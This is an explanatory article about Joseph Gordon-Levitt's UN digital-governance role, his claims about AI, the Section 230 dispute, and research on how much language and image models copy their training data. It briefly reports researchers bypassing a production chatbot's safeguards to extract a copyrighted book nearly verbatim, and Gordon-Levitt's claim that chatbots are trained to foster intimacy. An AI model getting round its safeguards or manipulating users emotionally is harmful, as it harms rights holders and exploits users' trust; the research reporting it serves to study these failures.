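# Joseph Gordon-Levitt's UN role and his warnings about AI

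## What did Gordon-Levitt say in October 2026, and in what role?

Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an American actor and filmmaker, has been the United Nations' Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance since February 2026. He is the first person to hold the position, which is unpaid. His job is to help the public understand how governments, companies and others might govern digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), but he has no role in making policy. In October 2026 The New York Times released a video in which he answered questions about the position and the dangers he sees in AI. His brief answers touched on several disputes that researchers, courts, companies and governments have been conducting at much greater length: where the abilities of AI systems come from, whether companies owe money to the people whose work and data they train on, how chatbots affect people who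 confide in them, how much of the economy a few firms could come to control, and who could stop those firms.

Gordon-Levitt is best known for films such as *Inception* and *500 Days of Summer* and for the television comedy *3rd Rock from the Sun*. He was interested in technology before the UN appointed him. According to the biography that the United Nations (2026) published on 24 February, he co-founded HITRECORD, an online community where people make creative work together, and has written several opinion articles arguing that people deserve compensation when companies train AI models on their content. He was also due to direct a thriller about AI. Before the UN announced his appointment, he had campaigned on the dangers of chatbots to children (Federation of American Scientists, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*) and on the legal immunity of social media platforms (Combs, 2026, *UN appoints actor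 Joseph Gordon-Levitt to new AI and tech role*).

### The interview

According to The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (10 October 2026), the Times asked him to record his answers on his phone, and he did so outside the UN before he went to address world leaders about the effects of AI. TheWrap also reports that he was on his way to the UN. Neither outlet names the meeting or links the recording to any of the several engagements he had in New York in the week of 21 September, when heads of government gather for the General Assembly.

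The video reached many readers through news reports. TheWrap printed the longest quotation from him. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt ostrzega przed AI w imieniu ONZ*, on the Polish film site Filmweb, goes through the exchange question by question. Tom's Guide's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt warns the real AI threat isn’t killer robots* includes an answer about the UN that TheWrap and The A.V. Club do not quote. The reports agree almost word for word where they overlap, but each outlet made different cuts, one of which matters.

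Gordon-Levitt first addressed why anyone should listen to an actor on this subject. He called it a "very fair question" and told viewers to read *Human Compatible* instead of listening to him. The book, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is about how to keep powerful AI systems under human control. He also told them to look up Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who now warns of its dangers, and recommended people who write about safety, policy and alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). He said viewers who did not want to read all that could treat him as "a shortcut", because he had read it.

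His second reason was that a lot of what needs to happen is a matter of communicating, as acting and filmmaking are in the end. He does not want the public to be "confused or apathetic" while fast-moving businesses design the future by themselves and for their own profit. His case for himself is fairly modest: he claims to have done the reading and to know how to reach an audience. Anyone can test the first claim by comparing what he says with what the people on his reading list say.

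When the Times asked what really worried him about AI, Gordon-Levitt objected to the question, saying that reducing the concerns to "one sound bite of fear" was one of the problems. TheWrap sets this answer against the fears then in the news, including a warning from a former employee of the AI company Anthropic that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In TheWrap's fuller quotation, he said there is "real validity" to the concern that AI could exterminate humanity, though it is not what really worries him. The A.V. Club and Filmweb both left out that concession, so someone who read only their versions could easily think he considers talk of extinction a distraction, which is a stronger position than the one he took.

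He said he worries about things that are "a lot more complicated and a lot more boring to talk about", and named the decline of democracy and the decline of human empathy. In the published quotations, he does not explain how he would measure either decline, when it began, or how much of it he attributes to AI rather than to social media, which he has criticised for longer. He then said that AI companies are betting they will "take over the entire economy", which would be "totalitarianism". The word normally describes a state that tries to control every part of its citizens' lives, so he is either stretching it to cover private firms or supposing that a firm with that much power would amount to a state. Tom's Guide reads the remark as a warning about where concentrated power could lead, not a claim that the outcome had arrived.

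His next point was about chatbots, which are programs that people converse with in ordinary language. Today's chatbots are built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then adjust the model towards the kinds of answers they want it to give, and much of a chatbot's manner comes from this adjustment.

Gordon-Levitt complained that these models "are being trained to hijack your intimacy", to befriend their users and get them to fall in love. He was claiming both that people form such attachments and that somebody trains the models for that purpose. The second claim, which is about intention, is more serious. Tom's Guide illustrated the remark with its own examples: chatbots that keep asking follow-up questions and assistants that remember details of a user's life. Gordon-Levitt gave no examples in the quotations.

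He then said, in the line that most of the coverage quoted, that people should not be scared of an AI but "concerned about the people building AI". He had been harsher in September, at a dinner that Time magazine gave for influential people in the field. *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’* (Dodds, 2026) reports him saying there that AI companies operate in such a way that the law "should be shutting them down". He objects to the companies and the incentives they work under, but does not oppose the technology. In his statement on taking up the UN role, he said he believed "this tech can do so much good for the world". The Creators Coalition on AI, which he co-founded in 2025, wants transparency, fair pay and protection from deepfakes in the entertainment industry, and The A.V. Club notes that it is not an anti-AI group.

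The Times also asked him what his title means. He admitted that it is a mouthful and said it means that digital technology should be "governed by people and for people". This combines two requirements, that people make the decisions and that they benefit from them. A company whose products everyone liked, or an unaccountable ruler, could in principle meet the second without meeting the first. He did not distinguish between the two, and neither does the UN's description of the role, which mentions both including many parties in decisions and making sure that technology serves human dignity and the public interest.

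He then defined AI as "nothing but algorithmically recombined, human-produced data", meaning that a program takes in what people have written, drawn and recorded, and rearranges it. The name "artificial intelligence", he said, "decenters humans" and suggests a "magical fictitious character" of the kind that science fiction has taught audiences to expect, when "really all it is is us".

Much of the rest of his case depends on the idea that an AI system is human work in another form. If it is, it makes sense to ask who did the work and whether anyone paid them. It also makes sense to look past the system to the company behind it, since on this view there is nobody else there to worry about. He drew the first of these conclusions in front of a UN audience, saying that it is possible to set up systems to "compensate people for their intellectual property and their personal data". Tom's Guide,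 which reported the remark, does not say at which meeting he made it, but does point out how much the mention of personal data broadens the proposal. Intellectual property belongs mainly to people who write, compose, film or invent, but personal data comes from everybody, so people who have never published anything would also have a claim.

Gordon-Levitt said "I don't know the answer" to the question of how a slow-moving UN could make Silicon Valley's fast-moving companies follow its rules. But he said even an agreement that took seven years would be worth starting on now. The A.V. Club described him as hopeful.

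### The UN role

The United Nations created the position for him and announced his appointment on 17 March 2026. The Internet Governance Forum, the UN body he works with, sets out the terms in a question-and-answer page titled *UN Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance*. His term runs for two years from February 2026, and the work is voluntary, as is usual for UN advocates and goodwill ambassadors. According to the page, the Global Advocate does not represent the United Nations or make policy, and the role consists of outreach, engagement and advocacy. He was therefore speaking only for himself when he told a dinner in New York that the law should shut companies down, although his title no doubt helps explain why reporters covered his remarks.

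The UN's accounts differ slightly on who chose him. According to the top of the Forum's page, it was the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, but according to an answer further down and the press release from the United Nations (2026), it was the Forum itself. The difference matters little, since the department provides the Forum's support. Li Junhua, the department's head, said in the release that the advocate would help connect "global digital policy discussions with everyday experience". This is the core of the job, because debates about digital governance take place largely among diplomats, engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, in a vocabulary that few outsiders know, and the UN wants somebody to turn them into stories that other people can follow.

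The terms also require him to take part in a minimum number of activities each year and allow him to raise funds where the UN authorises it. The Forum encourages him to work with its national, regional and youth branches, particularly in developing countries, where digital technology is spreading quickly but unevenly. Groups that want his help apply to the Forum's secretariat.

Gordon-Levitt used "human-centric" a little differently in the March release than he did in October. In March he said that conversations about digital technology tend to be "money-centric", with enormous sums flowing into the AI industry, and that profit incentives need human-centric ones to complement them. This was a mild position, since it left the profit motive in place. In the October video he also contrasted "human-centric" with a way of talking that puts the machine at the centre, and he described the companies'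 pursuit of profit as part of the danger.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the UN's forum for discussing public policy on the internet and digital technology. It grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The UN Secretary-General convenes it, and governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers attend on what the Forum calls an equal footing. They exchange information, compare practices and look for ways to cooperate, but they do not make rules. That is probably part of the reason the equal footing is possible, since a government has less cause to object to equal status with a company when neither can bind the other. The General Assembly used to renew the Forum's mandate for fixed periods and has recently made it permanent. Norway hosted the twentieth annual meeting at Lillestrøm in June 2025. According to Digital Watch's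 *Opening Ceremony*, the speakers at the opening included the Norwegian prime minister, the president of Mauritius, an executive vice-president of the European Commission and Gordon-Levitt, who called for stronger governance of AI.

The Forum traces the UN's programme of appointing well-known figures to 1997, and says successive Secretaries-General have since chosen people from art, sport, literature, entertainment and industry to carry the UN's messages to a wider public. UN agencies also have their own ambassadors. The United Nations' *SDG Media Zone* programme for 21 September 2026 lists Mary Maker, a goodwill ambassador for the UN Refugee Agency who founded an organisation that helps refugees into education, and Muzoon Almellehan, who holds the same title at the children's agency UNICEF. Gordon-Levitt's subject is more contentious than theirs. Hardly anyone campaigns against schooling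 for refugees, whereas AI governance sets companies with a great deal of money at stake against some of their critics, and the private sector is one of the groups the IGF exists to bring together.

He came to the role through the Forum. At the Lillestrøm meeting he also gave a half-hour talk on how AI is affecting film and the creative industries. UN Web TV has the recording, titled *Fireside Chat with Joseph Gordon-Levitt* (2025). He later addressed the General Assembly in New York when it reviewed the twenty years since the World Summit, and urged member states to take a more active approach to digital governance. The UN cited both appearances when it appointed him.

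In July 2026, Gordon-Levitt sent a video message of under three minutes to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In UN Web TV's *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026), he asked for policies that are effective, enforceable and fair, though in October he said he did not know how the UN could make companies comply.

On the morning of Monday 21 September, during General Assembly week, Gordon-Levitt was scheduled to open *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, a conference held by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies a few streets from UN headquarters. The president of Estonia was part of the same session. At one o'clock he was scheduled for a fifteen-minute session at the SDG Media Zone on children and AI, including the duties of companies, governments and families. He was also among the speakers and performers at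 the Monday gathering of Digital@UNGA, an event at UN headquarters organised by two UN agencies, according to a press release in THD's *Digital@UNGA 2026 invite toutes les voix à construire ensemble un avenir numérique* (2026). Queen Mathilde of Belgium, ministers and business leaders attended.

The role was therefore less new in October than the coverage implied. The A.V. Club used "new" in its headline, and the United Nations (2026) still called him "recently appointed" in its 1 September preview of the General Assembly. By 10 October, nearly seven months after the announcement, he had served about a third of his term.

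### The claims

Some of what he said in the video concerns questions of value that data could not settle, such as whether people ought to govern technology. But most of his warnings contain a factual claim that can be checked.

Gordon-Levitt's most basic claim is that AI is nothing but recombined human data. This is a strong claim, because a single important ability that came from another source would count against it. His proposal to compensate people assumes that somebody can work out who contributed what, or find a fair way to pay without knowing, and that companies would pay or the law could make them. His claims about chatbots depend on what companies reward in training, and on whether users become attached by design or as a by-product of training for something else. His remark about empathy needs evidence that empathy is falling and that AI has something to do with it. His remark about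 democracy needs the same two kinds of evidence.

The claim about the economy concerns what companies believe and are paying for, so their spending, forecasts and statements to investors are relevant evidence. Whether success would amount to totalitarianism depends on what owners could do with that much economic power and what governments could do to check them. His advice to worry about the builders rather than the AI depends on the harm AI does resulting from people's choices, rather than from behaviour that its makers neither intended nor knew how to prevent. His hope for the UN depends on whether countries could agree on a framework within seven years or so, whether companies would have to obey it, and whether it would still fit the technology when it took effect.

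## Why listen to an actor about AI?

Gordon-Levitt answered that people should read the researchers or, failing that, use him as a shortcut to them. An actor without expertise can be useful in this way if he reports the experts accurately and reaches people who would never have read them. His several years of campaigning on technology provide some evidence on both points. Specialists have checked his accuracy most closely in a dispute over an American law about internet platforms, and their assessment was unfavorable.

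### His record

He came to the subject partly through running HITRECORD. When one of its projects earns money, the company pays the people whose work appears in the final version. According to VentureBeat (2019), HITRECORD had 750,000 users, had recently raised $6.4 million and was about to pass $3 million in payments to contributors since 2010. Gordon-Levitt was chief executive and worked there 20 to 30 hours a week. He and his co-founder, Jared Geller, later took jobs at MasterClass, which sells online courses taught by well-known people. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt and HitRecord Top Execs Join MasterClass* reports that the HITRECORD site stayed free and independent and that the company continued to produce his films and television. He therefore has first-hand experience of dividing money among many contributors and answering for what strangers upload.

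In 2023, while Hollywood's actors and writers were on strike, Gordon-Levitt published "If artificial intelligence uses your work, it should pay you" in The Washington Post. He wanted the people whose work trains AI to receive residuals, the payments that actors, writers and directors get when a production they worked on earns more money later. Fox News reported that he wanted a new intellectual property law to force technology companies to pay. In a television interview that TheWrap covered, he said he was worried less about his own livelihood than about the camera operators and sound mixers he works with. The proposal drew objections from the start, including the Garrison Center's *Almost Everything’s Residual, But Not Everyone Is Owed Residuals*.

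His campaigning picked up in 2025. In March he joined the board of RadicalxChange, a foundation interested in new democratic and economic institutions. RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Joins Our Board* (2025) mentions his writing on "data dignity", roughly the idea that people should have a say over the data they produce and a share in its value. In June he went to the IGF meeting in Norway. Digital Watch's *AI and the future of work* describes a mostly optimistic session at the meeting, where Meta and OpenAI representatives showed tools for teaching and for helping people with poor sight. Gordon-Levitt criticised technology companies there for training AI on creative work without consent or payment.

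In September 2025 he attacked Meta over its chatbots' conversations with children in a video for the opinion section of The New York Times. He later called for companies to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until it meets safety standards. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* quotes him asking why companies could not build one tool to help cure diseases and another to help with national security. He answered that a single product that does everything will make more money.

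That December he spoke at a Fortune magazine conference and addressed the UN General Assembly. He also launched the Creators Coalition on AI with Natasha Lyonne and Daniel Kwan, according to Complex's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Compares AI Actor Tilly Norwood to Donald Duck*.

On 27 January 2026, Gordon-Levitt spoke to a committee at the Utah Capitol in favour of House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The Independent's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt blasts ‘amoral’ AI companies as a danger to children* reports that he told lawmakers he feared for his own children in a future dominated by "these amoral AI businesses". The bill was fairly light. It would have required companies building the most advanced AI to publish safety and child-protection plans, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican state, but on 12 February the White House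 sent the state's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). The majority leader of the Utah House then moved to set the bill aside, and according to Utah Public Radio (2026) it never received a final vote.

On 4 February he was in Washington to support the repeal of Section 230, a 1996 law under which websites are generally not liable for what their users post. For example, nobody can sue Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, over a customer's defamatory review, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had invited him to appear with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat. Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham were sponsoring the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would end the law after two years. The other speakers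 included a mother whose son died of fentanyl poisoning after meeting a dealer on Snapchat, and a state legislator whose son killed himself after someone extorted him on Instagram (Combs, 2026, *'No more impunity'*). Gordon-Levitt told the senators he wanted the bill to pass "100 to 0".

### His interests

Gordon-Levitt earns his living from the kind of work he wants AI companies to pay for. He is an actor, writer and director with more than three decades of film and television work, so a payment scheme could well benefit him, depending on how it divided the money. Fortune's *The Artist and the Algorithm* (2025) says he is also directing an AI thriller for Netflix, and he stands to gain from it because public anxiety about AI is unlikely to hurt ticket sales or subscriptions. These are ordinary interests and he has not hidden them, but they are a reason to check his claims about payment more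 carefully than his claims about, say, chatbots and children, where he has less to gain.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed to another interest after the September video. He asked what qualified an "actor and filmmaker" to weigh in on AI, and suggested that the answer was Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, a former board member of Meta's rival OpenAI. A spokesperson for The New York Times replied that the video had disclosed the connection, and that it was indirect and had no bearing on the piece. TheWrap's *Meta Suggests Joseph Gordon-Levitt Is Against Its AI* reports the exchange, and adds that McCauley was one of four board members who briefly removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that she lost her seat after he returned. The couple therefore have no obvious reason to favour OpenAI. In TheWrap's *High Anxiety*, Gordon-Levitt also criticises both OpenAI and Google for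 training models on copyrighted work without paying for it. The marriage may still have shaped his opinions, since his wife served on an AI company's board and fell out with its chief executive.

Gordon-Levitt was asking the Senate to end Section 230, a law his own company depends on. HITRECORD publishes what its users upload, so his financial interest ran against his campaign. He also said, in response to rumours, that nobody had paid him to support the bill.

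### The quarrel over Section 230

On Capitol Hill, he said that message boards and similar sites were neutral thirty years ago, like telephone companies, so it made sense to shield them. Today, he argued, a few giant businesses choose what people see, using algorithms that favour whatever holds attention and sells advertising, and they no longer deserve the shield. He called repeal "the right first step" and did not expect it to solve everything.

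Techdirt's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) replied that the history was wrong. Congress wrote the law in response to a lawsuit by the brokerage Stratton Oakmont against the online service Prodigy, over a user's post accusing the firm of misconduct. The judge held Prodigy liable because, by removing some posts from its forums, it had taken on responsibility for the ones it left up. The ruling gave every site a reason to stop moderating. Section 230 removed that penalty so that sites could choose what to publish and what to take down. The law was therefore meant for sites that pick and choose, and today's platforms have not outgrown it just because they are not neutral.

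Techdirt's second argument was about cost. The First Amendment protects most of what people post, so companies would win most of these lawsuits even without Section 230, but the law lets them win early. Techdirt estimates that getting a weak case dismissed costs $100,000 to $200,000 under Section 230, while winning the same case on First Amendment grounds costs $5 million or more. Techdirt has defended the law for years. But even if the gap is much smaller than it estimates, Meta could afford the higher bill and a small competitor might not, which would leave the large companies Gordon-Levitt complains about with less competition.

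Other critics argued that repeal would harm users. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that it would in effect require email and messaging services to read and legally assess every message before sending it. Fight for the Future, also a digital rights group, published an open letter, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt: Listen to Queer Youth on Section 230*, asking him to withdraw his support. The signatories predicted that sites afraid of lawsuits would remove anything about depression or gender identity, and that young people with unsupportive families would lose the places where they find help. They also objected to the groups he was associating with, particularly the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which they called homophobic. The journalist Taylor Lorenz covered the subject in a podcast episode, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt's Internet Censorship Crusade* (2026), whose description claims he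 has "absolutely no idea what he's talking about".

Gordon-Levitt answered within a week. In *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*, he thanked his critics and said he wanted to reform the law without eliminating all of its protections. He granted that a small business like HITRECORD could not pay the legal bills if it were liable for every upload. He supported the sunset bill as a bargaining strategy, he explained, because the big companies' lobbyists had defeated earlier attempts at reform and a deadline would force those companies to negotiate. He took his proposed reform from an article by the technologist Jaron Lanier, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and Allison Stanger. They distinguish between free speech, which is what a person says, and commercial amplification, which is what a platform's algorithm does with that speech to sell advertisements. He had corresponded with Tang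 before going to Washington, and she had warned him that any reform would have to avoid harming services such as the private messaging app Signal.

The clarification improved his position, but he still said that Section 230 treats platforms as neutral carriers, a category that does not appear in the law's text. He also had not told the senators about a bargaining strategy. He had asked them to vote for repeal, and the bill before them would repeal the law whether or not anyone had agreed on a replacement. A deadline would also put pressure only on companies that fear repeal. Techdirt maintains that Meta has been willing to give up Section 230 for years, whereas Combs reports that the technology sector has spent heavily to keep it. Both could be true if Meta can do without the law and most other companies cannot, but then the deadline would put the most pressure on the companies he least wants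 to hurt.

A California State Assembly analysis of a bipartisan resolution supporting the sunset bill gives almost the same reasoning as Gordon-Levitt, that two years' notice would bring the large companies into good-faith talks on reform. The idea has lost support in Washington. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March, senators of both parties largely rejected rolling back or ending the law (Lima-Strong, 2026).

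The episode shows a risk in using Gordon-Levitt as a shortcut, which is that he may rely on the wrong people. He had read about the subject, consulted a former minister and passed on what he learned fairly faithfully. But he took his account of the law from technologists with a strong view of it, and specialists in that law thought the account was wrong. On AI he relies on computer scientists for computer science, which is safer, but the same risk returns whenever he moves from the technology to law or economics.

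### Panic, symbolism and China

The libertarian magazine Reason objected to his UN appointment. Its article *Social Media Panic Lands Joseph Gordon-Levitt a U.N. Gig* criticised a video in which he blamed social media for an "epidemic of mental health issues and loneliness" and for a rise in polarisation and authoritarianism. It cited a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which 9 per cent of American teenagers said social media had a mostly negative effect on their lives and 32 per cent said a mostly positive one. The survey is a fair reply to the claim that most teenagers are miserable online, but it cannot show what social media does to them, because people are poor judges of what their lives would be like without something they have always had, and an average can hide serious harm to a minority. Still, the burden of proof was on Gordon-Levitt, because he was claiming an epidemic with a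 known cause.

Reason also expected the UN role to be "symbolic", and the terms of the role bear this out. In January, two months before the appointment, Gordon-Levitt had answered readers who distrusted the UN with *In praise of the United Nations*. He conceded that the institution may have deep flaws and that it is debatable whether it does even a good job, but called it "the least bad version of cooperation we have". This is a reason to have the UN, but it doesn't address the criticism that an advocate without powers will change nothing.

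At the Fortune conference in December 2025, Gordon-Levitt argued that a company that tries to put the public good first risks losing to "a competitor who's taking the low road", so the law has to hold all companies to the same standard. He dismissed talk of a race with China as "storytelling" that companies use to avoid safety checks. Stephen Messer, of the company Collective[i], objected from the audience that his arguments were falling apart in a "room full of AI people". Messer said that privacy concerns had destroyed the American facial recognition industry and that China had taken a commanding lead within six months. Fortune reports that Gordon-Levitt acknowledged that the issue was complex, complained that opponents of regulation often pick out bad laws to argue against all laws, and said "we have to find a good middle ground".

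Messer's example concerns one industry and, as reported, came without figures. The burden on a developer also depends on what a law requires. A duty to publish a safety plan, as in Utah, would be far less of a burden than a restriction on collecting the data it needs. Still, Messer found a real gap in Gordon-Levitt's argument. If a careful company loses to a careless one when no law binds them both, a careful country may too, and no American law can bind a Chinese company in China. Gordon-Levitt's own reasoning supports international agreement, which may be part of why he is drawn to the UN, but he did not make that case at the conference.

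### What celebrities can change

Researchers have found that famous people can sometimes sway the public considerably. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore studied Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama before the 2008 Democratic primaries. They checked whether Obama did better in places where she had more followers, as measured by subscriptions to her magazine and sales of books she had recommended. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013), they estimated that she brought him about a million extra votes. However, Winfrey had an unusually devoted audience, and voting for a candidate is simpler than understanding Gordon-Levitt's warnings about AI.

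An experiment in Indonesia comes closer to his situation. For *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Vivi Alatas and colleagues persuaded 46 celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million followers between them, to let the researchers send pro-vaccination messages from their Twitter accounts at random times. Users were far more likely to like or pass on a message when they could see that a celebrity had written it than when a similar message reached them without the famous name. The evidence that the campaign changed people's beliefs was only suggestive. Messages also spread less when they cited a source. If that holds for video, Gordon-Levitt's honest choice to begin his interview with a reading list made people less likely to share it.

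*Signifying the Public* (2015), by Dan Brockington and Spensor Henson, found that people in Britain respond rather weakly to celebrities who take up causes. About two-thirds of those surveyed could not connect a single celebrity with any of seven well-known charities. But people in power tend to believe that celebrities sway the public, so they give celebrities access.

This fits Gordon-Levitt's day in Washington quite well. *Senators are people too* describes breakfast in the Senate dining room, so many meetings with politicians and their staff that he lost count, a press conference and an appearance on CNN. Few researchers could arrange that. He was "not entirely sure I accomplished much", and the results so far justify the doubt, since the Utah bill died and Senate support for the sunset has weakened. Neither outcome is much evidence of how persuasive he is, because a White House memo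 carries more weight than an actor's testimony in most Republican legislatures.

Likes on his newsletter, *Joe's Journal*, give a rough idea of which subjects he can draw attention to. Among its posts from the winter of 2025–26, his piece on the Utah child-safety bill had about 8,300 likes, his account of the Washington trip about 4,900, and the announcement of the Creators Coalition on AI, the cause closest to his own profession, about 600.

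### A "confused or apathetic" public

Gordon-Levitt justified his role by the danger that people would be "confused or apathetic" while companies design the future. Polls show little sign of apathy. When the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, half said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. In Utah, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the announcement of House Bill 286 published by Utah Policy, claimed that 90 per cent of the state's voters supported the bill. Real support was probably softer, because the figure comes from the bill's own side and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children. Gordon-Levitt himself has described a public that is not apathetic, saying that Americans of all parties distrust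 the big technology companies and mostly agree that laws should protect children from them.

Confusion is easier to find, even among people who care enough to act. Fight for the Future printed a sample of the 1,783 comments on its letter to Gordon-Levitt. Most of the commenters understood that they were defending Section 230, but a few wrote as though it were the new restriction, and one warned that it "will ruin online businesses". An advocate who could explain such issues clearly and correctly would help the public, but Gordon-Levitt added to the confusion about this law.

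Utah also suggests that his diagnosis leaves out party politics. Voters there seem to have been neither indifferent to the bill nor especially confused about it, and the governor, Spencer Cox, shared some of Gordon-Levitt's concerns. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* quotes Cox saying that government should not regulate the development of AI, but that it becomes "the government's business" when a company gives a child a sexualised chatbot. The bill still failed after the White House opposed it. Better communication might have made its supporters louder, but they would still have needed legislators willing to defy a president of their own party.

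## Is AI nothing but recombined human data?

When Gordon-Levitt calls AI "algorithmically recombined, human-produced data", he could mean that AI cannot work without human data, that it copies the data and returns pieces of it in a new order, or that it can do nothing beyond what people have already done. At the Sundance film festival in early 2026 he made only the first claim, saying that generative AI "doesn't work at all without all that human input" (HitRecord's *Hollywood Reporter* has the transcript). The words "nothing but", which he used in the October video, make a much stronger claim.

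### Lanier's argument

As in his proposal for reforming Section 230, Gordon-Levitt was drawing on Jaron Lanier, who pioneered virtual reality and has worked at Microsoft since 2006. He read Lanier's book *Who Owns the Future?* while playing Edward Snowden in a film and credits it with turning him against the business model of social media.

Lanier's slogan is "there is no AI". He accepts that the software works, but objects to the story people tell about it. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) explains that Lanier compares a language model to Wikipedia, a huge document that many people put together, except that most of the model's contributors did not volunteer and nobody can see who they are. He had earlier argued, similarly, that machine translation programs rely on the work of human translators, which enriches whoever runs the computers while the AI gets the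 credit. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) summarises a talk in which he proposes explaining a model's output by calculating which people's contributions influenced it most.

In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, Lanier called this a "pragmatic argument". He said that treating AI as an alien intelligence paralyses people, while treating it as a collaboration gives them something to do. He described his framing as "equally valid", so he did not rule out the other one. Gordon-Levitt has turned this advice about how to look at AI into a claim about what AI is. The advice may still be good if the claim is false, but it can't show what AI can do.

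Lanier did make one testable claim in the same interview that goes nearly as far as Gordon-Levitt's. He said that the models contain no representation of ideas and can only mash things up.

On 30 September 2026 Gordon-Levitt applied the argument to Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character promoted as an actress. Eline Van der Velden, who runs the AI studio Particle 6, created the character and calls it "a new paintbrush". In a clip that Complex reported, Gordon-Levitt replied that a performance needs a performer. He argued that nobody says Donald Duck gave a performance, and that people instead credit the artists, writers, animators and voice actors who created him.

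The comparison with Donald Duck is a good reason not to call Norwood an actress, but it poorly describes how the pictures are made. Donald Duck's animators drew his movements and knew whom they were drawing, while the people whose films a video model learned from had no idea that they were helping to make Norwood. The fact that Norwood is not a person also does not mean that its makers' software only recombines human data. A chess program is not a person either, and it often finds moves that no human player had considered.

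### How a model learns from text

At Sundance, Gordon-Levitt said that AI companies break human work into tokens and find the statistical probabilities between them. This is a fair layman's account of pretraining, the first stage of building a language model.

Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be several. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

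Suppose a training text contains "The ship sailed into the harbour", and after "The ship sailed into the" the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.25. The training program scores this prediction by its loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. With base-2 logarithms, which measure the loss in bits, the loss is −log₂ 0.25 = 2. If the model had given "harbour" a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been 1, and at 0.01 it would have been about 6.6.

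The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. For each weight, it calculates the slope, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if the weight grew slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight is 0.300, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the new weight is 0.300 − 0.001 × 2 = 0.298. After many such changes, "harbour" is a little more likely to follow those words, and the program repeats the process for trillions of other tokens.

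During training, a language model can improve its predictions by memorising how a particular sentence continues or by learning a general pattern, such as that ships tend to sail into harbours. Learning the pattern also helps it predict sentences that were not in the training text. Every large model does some of both, and the dispute over copying is about how much of each.

The model writes by repeatedly picking a token according to its probabilities and adding it to the text. Everything it writes is therefore a rearrangement of old tokens, in the same way that every English novel is a rearrangement of old words, so recombination in this sense proves very little.

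The claim that AI depends on human data is well supported. A language model's English comes from people who wrote English, and later stages of training, such as adjusting the model towards answers that people rate highly, start from what pretraining produced. Whether AI companies owe those people anything is a separate question.

### How much do models copy?

Models can reproduce some books at length. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models short passages from books and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. This test is demanding, because a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. Yet Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to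 reproduce such passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a 2009 fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13 per cent. The gap is probably due to a famous book, and quotations from it, appearing many times in the training text.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but these sometimes fail. Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues bypassed those in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted nearly all of the same Harry Potter book, almost word for word (*Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, 2026).

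The evidence for Gordon-Levitt's description is even more direct for pictures. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In theory, a model that did this perfectly for its training set could only reproduce the training images. In *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models*, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli (2024) traced the novelty of real models' pictures to two limits in the networks' design. The network cleans up each part of a picture using only the area around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere. Each small area therefore moves towards a patch of some training image, with little influence from distant parts of the picture. The result is a mosaic of patches, which also helps explain why image models used to give people too many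 fingers.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this into equations and used them to predict which picture a trained network would make from given starting noise. For small networks of this type, the equations accounted for roughly nine-tenths or more of the variation in a typical picture. That is very close to what Gordon-Levitt means by recombination. But these networks were simple and made tiny pictures. When they tested a network that also had attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another, the figure fell to about three-quarters. Commercial image and video models are far larger and rely heavily on attention, so the theory explains only part of what they do.

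A language model cannot mostly be copying its training text, because it is too small to store more than a small fraction of it. John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* by training models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight).

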